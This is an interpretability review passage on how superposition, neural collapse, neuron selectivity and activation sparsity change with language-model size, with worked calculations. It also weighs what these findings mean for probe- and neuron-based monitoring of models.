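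Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line at right angles to that plane. Each feature interferes only with the others in its own game. An SAE would return a list of five separate directions, which doesn't show this grouping. Ivanov and colleagues recover it from the matrix WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature directions. Renumbering the features doesn't change this matrix, and its eigenspaces separate the plane from the line.

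Elhage and colleagues' total of squared overlaps is ½ for rock and for each arrow on the clock face, and 1 for heads. Five unrelated features in the same positions would have the same totals, so neither the totals nor the eigenspaces can show whether an arrangement is meaningful or accidental.

Co-occurrence in text is one source of further evidence, but intervening on a network can show that an arrangement matters when correlations cannot. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated, yet the network's city vectors formed a map. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on with an R² of 0.98. Removing the map directions cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%, while removing everything else left it at 93%.

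### The equal-angle arrangement

One line of research treats even separation as the ideal. When researchers keep training an image classifier long after it reaches perfect accuracy, its last-layer activations for each class tend to gather at a single point, and the class averages spread out evenly. This pattern is called *neural collapse*. If we subtract the overall average from each class average, the resulting C vectors have equal length, and every pair has a cosine of −1/(C − 1). The three arrows on the clock face are the case C = 3. The arrangement doesn't reflect meaning, so the average for cars is as far from the average for trucks as it is from the average for dogs.

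Predicting the next token is also classification, with one class per token. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, tested whether language models approach the same arrangement as they grow. They trained models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, for 1, 3 or 10 passes through the data. The models combined six widths, from 64 to 1,024, with five depths, from 1 to 12 layers, so width and depth varied separately while the text stayed the same. This was not possible in the comparisons between released models.

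For each of 29,233 tokens, they averaged the last-layer activations at the positions just before that token. A perfect equal-angle arrangement needs at least C − 1 dimensions, so none of these models could reach it. Wu and Papyan could only ask whether larger models came closer:

- The average cosine between class vectors fell with width and depth, down to a plateau of about 0.001.
- The variation in the cosines, relative to their average, *rose* with size. Wu and Papyan suggest that interference became concentrated in certain pairs of tokens.
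- The distances between class vectors, on a logarithmic scale, became more uniform with size.
- The activations for each token became less spread out relative to the distances between tokens, more so with width than with depth.
- Choosing the token with the nearest class average agreed more often with the model's own prediction.

More training and stronger weight decay generally strengthened these trends. Part of the link with performance also held among models of the same size. Among 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of the training data, evenness of spacing accounted for about half of the variation in loss on new text.

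### Which of these trends survive

The first result is weaker than it looks. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that subtracting the average fixes the mean cosine by arithmetic. The C centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. If they all have length r, expanding that square gives

0 = Cr² + C(C − 1)r² × (mean cosine),

and the mean cosine is −1/(C − 1) however the vectors are arranged. Take four vectors, two pointing left and two pointing right. Two of the six pairs have cosine 1 and four have cosine −1, so the mean is −⅓. Four vectors pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron have the same mean, although all their angles are equal.

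For 29,233 tokens, the fixed value is −0.00003. Wu and Papyan's averages could differ from this value only because the vectors had unequal lengths, and Wu and Papyan found that the lengths became more equal in larger models. The fall in average cosine may therefore reflect only this change in length, not the angles between vectors.

The second result has a similar problem, because the measure divides the spread of the cosines by their average. For random directions, the spread shrinks by a factor of 4 from width 64 to width 1,024. If the average shrank by a factor of 10, the ratio would rise by a factor of 2.5 even though the cosines had become more uniform. The more even distances are better evidence, and they suggest more uniform spacing.

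The score for spread within a token's activations depends on their scale because it divides the variance by the fourth power of the distance between class averages, rather than the square. Multiplying every activation by 10 therefore cuts the score to a hundredth, although the tokens are no easier to separate. Abrahao used the same power in an earlier version of the work and found a 145-fold improvement with size in the Pythia models. The difference in width between the smallest and largest models accounted for a factor of 64. With the square, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. Wu and Papyan found that class vectors grew longer in wider models, so scale probably explains part of the improvement they measured as well. It can't explain the better agreement with the nearest class average, because rescaling doesn't change which average is nearest.

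Abrahao then measured shares of the total variance, which don't depend on scale, in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In all but one model, 79–91% of the variance came from differences between contexts that preceded the same token. Differences between ten broad groups of tokens made up only 4–12%. Neither share changed consistently with model size. Abrahao argues that the variance within a token is mostly stored information about context, so there is no reason for a larger model to eliminate it.

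Training mattered more than model size. In Pythia, the share between groups peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, fell to about 6%, and partly recovered in four of the six sizes. If models are compared at different points in training, a difference due to training could therefore be mistaken for an effect of size.

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) saw a related sequence in small transformers trained on artificial languages. In one language, each of the eight labels combined one of two colours with one of four shapes, as in "red circle". Early in training, labels that shared a colour or shape had similar vectors. With enough capacity and training, the angles between the vectors became more nearly equal, and this similarity faded.

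This loss would limit how well a probe generalises. Suppose the eight vectors are at equal angles to one another, and a researcher builds a "red" probe by subtracting the average of the four blue vectors from the average of three of the red ones. The probe gives 0.38 for those three, −0.29 for the blue ones and exactly 0 for the fourth red label, which was not used to build it. If each vector is instead the sum of a colour part and a shape part of equal length, the fourth label scores about four-fifths as high as the other reds. The probe generalises because related cases overlap. In the Pythia and OLMo 2 model families, grouping by category partly returned late in training, so the artificial languages may exaggerate how far this grouping fades.

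### What a change in average overlap can show

A change in average overlap can come from unrelated features, from related ones or from something common to all of them. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found that cosines between input token vectors are mostly positive in almost all the models it examined, which would happen if the vectors shared a component. If that component is the same in every vector, it raises the average overlap but adds the same amount to every token's score, so it doesn't change which token scores highest.

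The table shows how the other two sources combine in a hypothetical set of 1,000 features. Each feature has a cosine of ½ with a few related features and overlaps randomly with the rest.

| Width | Related features | Typical overlap with unrelated features | Mean squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.032 | 0.00349 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.00275 |
| 4,000 | 14 | 0.016 | 0.00375 |

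From the first row to the second, the average falls by 21%, but each feature overlaps with related features exactly as much as before. From the first to the third, the average rises by 7% even though overlap with unrelated features halves. A change in the average therefore doesn't show whether a deception probe has become better at distinguishing deception from fiction or sarcasm, or noisier on unrelated text. To find out, researchers would have to measure overlap with related and unrelated features separately, and test the probe on texts where features that usually occur together occur separately.

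## How selective single neurons are in small and large models

Two models can have the same angles between feature directions and still differ in how many features each neuron responds to. Selective neurons are useful for monitoring because a monitor could read them directly, without a trained probe. Researchers have compared neurons in model families ranging from 70 million to 66 billion parameters. The best evidence indicates that as models grow, the number of highly selective neurons rises but their share of all neurons falls, and the rest remain unselective.

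### Probes limited to a few neurons

An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its accuracy doesn't show whether one neuron carries the feature or a thousand do. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited the probe to k neurons and measured how its accuracy changed with k, a method called *sparse probing*. They started with the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. They trained a probe on these neurons, kept those with the largest weights and retrained, repeating this until k had fallen from 256 to 1. If a probe on one neuron does nearly as well as a probe on 256, the feature has something close to a dedicated neuron.

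They scored each probe by its F1, 2PR/(P + R), which is 1 for a perfect probe. Precision P is the share of the probe's detections that are correct, and recall R is the share of real cases it detects.

The subject models were seven members of the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 features and took the best layer of each model. On average, larger models concentrated a feature in fewer neurons, but the kinds of feature differed:

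- Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated with size.
- Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed.
- Some very simple properties of the text were more concentrated in the *smallest* models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two causes. Models may learn features in order of usefulness, so that small models have neurons for common features and only larger models have neurons for rarer ones. Larger models may also split a feature into finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, and a large one separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. If these three uses are equally common and every neuron detects its feature perfectly, the best single neuron in the large model detects words in capitals with a precision of 1 but a recall of only ⅓. F1 therefore falls from 1 in the small model to 0.5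 in the large one, even though the large model's neurons are more specific.

A low score at k = 1 can therefore mean either superposition or a feature made of finer ones. Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish the two. Only one of the capitals neurons would respond to any given word, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to the phrase "social security". Each of the three also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

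The upward trend also describes the best neurons rather than typical ones. The 70M model has about 12,000 neurons and the 6.9B model about 524,000, so the search in the larger model had over 40 times as many candidates. A selective neuron may also have little effect on the model's performance. Setting a French-detecting neuron to zero raised loss on French text by 8% in the 70M model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model.

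### Dead neurons and token detectors

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT models use a ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active. Many neurons never became active on over 20 million tokens of varied text, and Voita and colleagues call these *dead*. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. Larger models had more dead neurons, and the rest were active less often. These findings apply to the first half of the network, while the second half had practically no dead neurons at any size.

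They also counted *token detectors*, neurons that respond to a handful of tokens and almost nothing else. A neuron counted if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Larger models had more token detectors. The 66B model had 5,351, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons.

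Token detectors are selective in a strict sense, but dead neurons respond to nothing in the sample, so they are neither monosemantic nor polysemantic. They also give no evidence about how selective the active neurons are. If 700 of 1,000 neurons die and the number of features stays the same, the other 300 may have to share more features than before. But a large model may still have enough active neurons to avoid this. A layer of the 66B model has 36,864 neurons, so even with 70% of them dead it has about 11,000 active ones, compared with 3,072 neurons in total in a layer of the 125M model.

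Some of the dead neurons may simply be very specialised. A neuron that responds on average once in 100 million tokens would look dead in a sample of 20 million about four times out of five. Voita and colleagues consider this possible and think it would support their explanation. They suggest that early layers deal mostly with words and short phrases, which are few enough for a large model to have dedicated neurons for some of them, while later layers handle far more concepts than they have neurons. If that is right, dedicated neurons are easier to find for vocabulary than for the abstract properties that a monitor would be built to detect.

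One kind of selective neuron appeared only in the smaller OPT models. These neurons switched on and off repeatedly depending only on a token's position in the text, and in one layer of the 125M model, all the positions were divided between ten of them. Design mattered as well as size, since the 350M model, which normalises its activations after each block instead of before, had no dead neurons.

### Automated explanations

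A third approach measures how well a short description of a neuron predicts its activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write the descriptions. A language model then used each description to guess the neuron's activations on further text. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which reuses the method, explains that the score is the correlation between guessed and actual activations.

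The method worked worse on larger subject models. OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, suggests that later layers may be harder to explain. A neuron with a low score isn't necessarily polysemantic, so this may not contradict the sparse probing result, although it appears to. The explainer may have missed the pattern, since average scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and people still did better than GPT-4. High scores also need careful interpretation, because *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

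*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that scores rose with width instead. It scored explanations of neurons by how accurately they classified examples, with 0.5 as chance. Three ordinary models, with widths in the ratio 1 to 4 to 32, scored 0.565, 0.605 and 0.667. Each score is an average over only 100 neurons. A model of the greatest width that kept only its strongest activations scored 0.866, a larger gain than the increase in width produced.

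### Neurons that recur across models

All these studies either search for good neurons or average over many. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, instead divided each model's neurons into two groups and followed both as the models grew. One group, which they call *Rosetta Neurons*, consists of neurons that have a counterpart in an independently trained model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* had earlier looked for such neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights, on the hypothesis that neurons shared between models are more likely to be monosemantic.

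To find counterpart neurons in two models of similar size, Dravid and colleagues ran both models on the same text, about 10 million tokens long. Different models split text into different tokens, so the researchers compared activations over the stretches of text between token boundaries that both models shared. They then correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, and counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most similar neuron in the opposite model.

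The rule sets no minimum correlation, so matched neurons need not be nearly identical. It also allows each neuron only one match, so if a model has three near-copies of a neuron, at most one can match and the other two count as unmatched. Duplication in larger models could therefore make recurring neurons look rarer than they are. Dravid and colleagues repeated the analysis with a looser rule that accepts any of the k most similar neurons. They found more matches, but the number grew with model size at about the same rate as under the original rule.

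The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of matches followed a power law,

number of recurring neurons = c × N^α,

where N is the average number of neurons in the two models. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the pair of families. An exponent below 1 means that the number rises but the share falls. If N doubles, there are 41–62% more recurring neurons, but their share of all neurons falls by 19–29%. Over a fifty-fold increase in N, the number grows by a factor of 7 to 15, and the share drops to between 14% and 31% of its starting value.

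Two checks suggest that this trend did not arise by chance from larger models offering more candidates for matching. Untrained networks gave very few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size. Trained networks also gave only about 20 to 100 matches when the researchers shuffled the text positions in one model so that its activations no longer lined up with the other's.

### Scoring selectivity

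When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Dravid and colleagues took the cosine between this vector and each token's vector in the language model head, which gives one number per token. They then measured whether a few tokens stand out, using *excess kurtosis*:

(average of (s − μ)⁴) / (variance)² − 3,

where s is a token's cosine and μ the average over all tokens. The fourth power gives extreme values great weight. Cosines that follow a bell curve score 0, and a neuron that strongly promotes or suppresses a few tokens scores well above 0.

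In Pythia, the average score of recurring neurons rose with model size, while the average for the remaining neurons fell slightly and stayed near zero. In OPT and Qwen2.5, scores also rose for recurring neurons and were near zero for the rest. Dravid and colleagues call this split the *Neuron Polarization Effect*.

The score is only a proxy for whether a neuron has one meaning. A neuron that promotes ten animal words gets the same score as one that promotes five animal words and five tax terms just as strongly. A neuron that detects a single concept but affects the output only through later layers could score near zero. So the scores alone don't establish that the remaining neurons are polysemantic, and there is a competing claim that most neurons have one main function.

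Width can also raise the score by itself. Suppose a neuron's vector has a cosine of 0.32 with ten tokens out of 50,000, and the other token vectors point in random directions. At width 1,000, the random cosines have a standard deviation of 0.032, and the excess kurtosis is about 2. At width 4,000, the standard deviation is 0.016 and the excess kurtosis is about 28, although the neuron promotes the same ten tokens just as strongly. The overlap between trained token vectors shrinks less with width than in this example, so the real effect is probably smaller. Width also can't create a difference between two groups of neurons that have no outlying tokens, so the gap between recurring and remaining neurons is firmer evidence than the size of the rise.

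In a separate test on vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron, with maps of where it responded, and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. In all three kinds of vision model they tested this way, the share of neurons that GPT-5.4 judged monosemantic rose with model size among recurring neurons and fell among the others. To check its judgments, they asked it to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. One family, DINOv3, showed no clear growth in the number of recurring neurons. Its developers had added training constraints on the intermediate layers, which Dravid and colleagues suspect changed how features are arranged among neurons.

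### How an average can hide two opposite trends

The table shows two hypothetical models. The larger has 16 times as many neurons as the smaller. The number of recurring neurons grows with an exponent of 0.5, so the larger model has 4 times as many of them.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 100,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Recurring neurons | 10,000 (10%) | 40,000 (2.5%) |
| Average selectivity of recurring neurons | 6 | 24 |
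| Average selectivity of the others | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Average selectivity of all neurons | 0.96 | 0.96 |

As models grow, the recurring neurons become four times as selective, while the others become slightly less selective. The average stays the same because the recurring neurons also make up a shrinking share of the total, and these changes happen to cancel out. A median would show only the small decline among the other neurons.

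Sampling adds to the problem, because 100 neurons picked at random would include about ten recurring ones in the smaller model but only two or three in the larger. Zimmermann (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 human responses on 767 units in nine vision models, about 85 units per model, and found no effect of model size on how interpretable the units were. This result could reflect either no trend or two opposite trends that cancel out.

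The two early results on language models may be compatible for the same reason. Sparse probing picks out the best neurons for a feature, and these can improve with size while average explanation scores fall. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the fall. Testing it would require computing explanation scores separately for recurring neurons and other neurons.

### A possible explanation

Dravid and colleagues propose that neurons polarise because a network has limited room for clean features. Their model ranks features by importance, and the feature of rank r has importance r^(−β) for some β above 1. Each feature has an *isolation score*, s_r, which is the variance it contributes to the neuron that carries it most cleanly, divided by that neuron's variance from everything else. A score of 1 means the feature accounts for half of the neuron's variance.

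The network divides a fixed budget of isolation among the features so as to maximise

the sum of r^(−β) × log(1 + s_r), with the sum of s_r at most κN,

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, since cleaning up a muddled feature helps more than polishing a clean one. At the best allocation, a little extra isolation is worth the same for every feature that receives any, which gives

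s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for ranks up to r₀, and 0 beyond.

The total isolation grows as r₀^β and must equal κN, so the cutoff r₀ and the number of features clean enough to recognise in another model both grow as N^(1/β). If a feature has the same isolation s in two models, and everything else in the two neurons is unrelated, the neurons' activations correlate at s/(1 + s), which is 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.9 for s = 9. Neurons with well-isolated features therefore match across models, while neurons with poorly isolated features have no clear match because each model mixes the features differently.

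If β = 2, quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the number of recurring neurons, so their share halves. Their average isolation doubles, while the isolation left for each remaining neuron halves. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. The model assumes that the average isolation across all neurons is κ at every size, so size changes only how unequally isolation is spread among them.

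The prediction that the remaining neurons will still represent several features each also depends on a network's features increasing in number at least as fast as its neurons. If the number of features stopped growing, a large enough network could isolate each one in its own neuron. Dravid and colleagues recovered the predicted exponents from artificial data, but they had built the predicted isolation scores into that data. Their test shows that the matching procedure can detect such a pattern, but it doesn't show that training produces one.

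### Specialised neurons

The theory also implies that larger models should have recurring neurons for rarer features. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that most activated each recurring neuron in Pythia and sorted them by type of document. As the models grew, code and mathematics made up more of these passages relative to their share of the text, while general prose and conversation made up less. A random sample of other neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so the shift was not due to larger models training on more code.

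Two neurons with similar top examples can differ greatly in how selective they are. One recurring neuron in Pythia 6.9B responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages, taking the functions with the highest average activation until they had as much text as the collection's JavaScript portion. The selection matched the true JavaScript set with an F1 of 0.98. They repeated this with a neuron from the same layer that had no counterpart in the other model, though a language model had also labelled its most activating passages as JavaScript-related. This neuron's selection scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection, because the neuron also responded to PHP and other web code.

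This is a single case from one model, so it doesn't show that such detectors improve with size. It also doesn't show that the same detectors appear in models of different sizes, because Dravid and colleagues matched neurons only between models of similar size. A neuron in Pythia 6.9B can have a counterpart in OPT 6.7B but none in Pythia 160M, and the shift towards specialised text suggests that this is true of many neurons.

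## Whether neurons can be read directly at every model size

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons are understandable on their own. If so, a monitor could read a model's neurons directly at any size, without a probe or an SAE. Studies published the following month tested parts of the argument on language models. They indicate that larger models use a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number.

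### Image networks over a 300-fold range of sizes

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped find the early evidence for polysemantic neurons. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One neuron in such a classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense. Cammarata now attributes this to weak tools and flaws in the network's design. After later design improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

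Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where the larger ones had several neurons for specific cars. Superposition instead predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine *unrelated* features.

The best-known example of such a combination was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

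Even if neurons can be read directly at every size, they don't match one to one between sizes. A monitor that detects cars from one neuron in a small network would need to read several in a large one, and the small network may have no neuron for vans alone. The result also comes from image classifiers, and language models have to represent many more kinds of things.

### The 90% estimate

Most current language models use a *gated* MLP block, in which two directions determine each neuron's activation:

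a = (u·h) × σ(g·h).

Here h is the vector entering the block, and u and g are learned. The function σ is usually a smooth function similar to the ReLU, such as SiLU, which multiplies its input z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The second factor acts as a gate. If g·h is 3, the gate is open, and u·h values of 2 and −2 give activations of 5.7 and −5.7. If g·h is −3, the same values give only −0.3 and 0.3. A neuron can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's *poles* and judges them separately.

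Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, though the two jobs could differ. A monitor can tell which pole is active by checking the sign of the neuron's activation.

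Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on several choices:

- *How weak an activation counts.* A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Including weak activations mostly adds related jobs like these.
- *How to set the threshold.* The top 1% of activations covers equally many tokens for every neuron. Everything above half the maximum covers many tokens for some neurons and few for others.
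- *What counts as one thing.* An auditor could count similar idioms in two languages as one job or two.
- *What the auditing tool can see.* The Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations often came just before the word "boat", but the tool only looked at earlier text.

Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and found that, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata considers all these numbers rough.

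According to the essay, many neurons that look polysemantic began with a single function that then broadened, a pattern it calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last uses would call the neuron polysemantic.

The estimate is far above the 2023 figure of under 2% for GPT-2, but the difference doesn't show a trend with size because the model, the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron all changed. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

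### Testing neurons in one language model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-authored. The model's MLP blocks consist of many small networks, called experts, and a *router* chooses a few of them for each token. One further expert, the shared expert, runs on every token.

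The researchers first tested how many neurons the model needs for each token. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping only the 320 with the strongest activations (7.8%) and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

To see what the neurons do, they then traced which earlier neurons drove each one in a given context and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

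Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the description undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone. This applies where the neuron is strongly active.
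- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison. A description such as "Colorado" will separate a neuron's passages from random text even if it would fail on passages about Utah. A highly accurate judge can also raise many false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The judge finds 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 others, so only 16% of its detections are correct.

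Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Their claim is mainly about strong activations, those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which account for most of the neuron's influence.

The choice of text could matter too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on less ordinary material, including patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts and attempts to bypass safety training. A monitor would have to handle some of these inputs, and neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text may behave differently on them.

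### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Researchers usually judge a neuron by the text that activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at the neuron's output instead. Since the vector a neuron adds is fixed, two unrelated inputs can lead it to add the same thing.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output has a single meaning, even though these inputs have little in common and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

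This makes the neuron easier to understand but doesn't make it a good detector, because a hacking monitor that read the John neuron would also flag Bible study. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by both what activates them and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

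Part 1 also reports that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Facts are more spread out across neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, but these generally represent concepts related to the fact.

### The share falls but the number rises

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from one model, so it can't show whether sparsity changes with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were *dense*, meaning that every neuron runs on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token.

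In all four dense families, the share of neurons fell with size. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the smallest has about 37,000 neurons and the largest about 1.33 million:

- 37.9% of 37,000 is about 14,000 neurons per token;
- 21.5% of 1.33 million is about 286,000 neurons per token.

The total grows 36-fold while the share shrinks to 0.57 of its former value, so the number rises about 20-fold (36 × 0.57). It also rises in the other families. Because the families cover different size ranges, the last column gives the average rise each time the parameter count doubles.

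| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

The largest Gemma 3 model keeps 21.5% of its neurons on each token, so it keeps the average neuron on 21.5% of tokens. The figure for the smallest model is 37.9%, so by this measure neurons in the largest model are more selective. But a neuron that matters on about one token in five does much more than detect a rare concept. Descriptions that cover only the strongest 3% of activations at each pole would miss most of those tokens.

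These counts are best read as upper limits. The test keeps the strongest activations, but a weaker one can matter more if its neuron adds a longer vector or one that later layers depend on, so a better selection might need fewer neurons. The loss budget also shrinks in absolute terms as models improve. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 but 0.058 for one with a loss of 2, which could account for part of the increase in the number of neurons needed.

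In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in the share with a different test. For each activation vector, they kept the largest entries until these made up a chosen fraction of the total absolute value. If the entries are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, keeping 75% of the total leaves the 8 and the 4 and drops the other three of the five entries, so the sparsity is 60%. They then looked for the highest sparsity at which a model kept at least 99% of its accuracy, averaged over nine tasks.

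In Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5, the tolerable sparsity generally rose with model size. The trend was uneven, which Szatkowski and colleagues attribute to width and depth growing at different rates, especially in Qwen. The trend also varied considerably between tasks. Larger models can therefore do without a larger share of their activations, whether measured by loss or task accuracy, but this is not evidence against the rise in the number they need.

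### Does a larger number mean more crowding?

Under the k/m rule, interference depends on the number of active features per dimension, so a rise in the number of neurons doesn't by itself mean more interference. The number of needed neurons is a rough estimate of the number of active features, since several neurons can add the same feature.

The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and a width of 640, and the largest has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The table shows the number of neurons needed divided by the width, first for an average layer and then for all layers together.

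| Model | Needed neurons per layer | Per dimension, one layer | Per dimension, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 780 | 1.2 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4,600 | 0.86 | 53 |

The 20-fold rise is compatible with either more or less interference, depending on how long neurons' outputs stay in the residual stream. The larger model is about 30% less crowded if later layers quickly erase what each neuron adds, but more than twice as crowded by the last layer if everything stays. Shone and Dunlap's finding that outputs keep their meaning across layers makes the second case possible, but doesn't show how long the outputs remain.

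### Expert routing can make neurons look selective

The 7.8% figure from Tigges and colleagues leaves out the shared expert, which they did not prune. According to inneratom-ai, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. This matches a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same budget. That is higher than 7.8%, but the model is still sparser than the largest Gemma 3 model.

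Routing also affects how selective the neurons look, because an expert only processes the tokens that the router sends it. Suppose a neuron would respond to numbers, place names and punctuation, but its expert only receives numbers. The neuron will then activate only on numbers and look like a number detector, because the router never sent its expert the other tokens.

To measure how selective neurons are, inneratom-ai checked whether each neuron's strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, the study replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups found by *k-means*, a standard method for grouping similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens.

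The check did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token being processed, so the result may not apply to that model. Selectivity that comes from routing is also real in one sense, because the neuron never receives the tokens routed to other experts while the model runs normally. A monitor could use this selectivity, but it is a property of the router and neuron together, and a dense model of the same size has no router to provide it.

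### Compression in the residual stream

A model can have clean neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that typical language models compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons, and gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
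- Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it is worth.
- VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into simpler components, finds fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

In Gemma 3 27B, for example, 1.33 million neurons all add their vectors to a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, most of those vectors would have to overlap with others.

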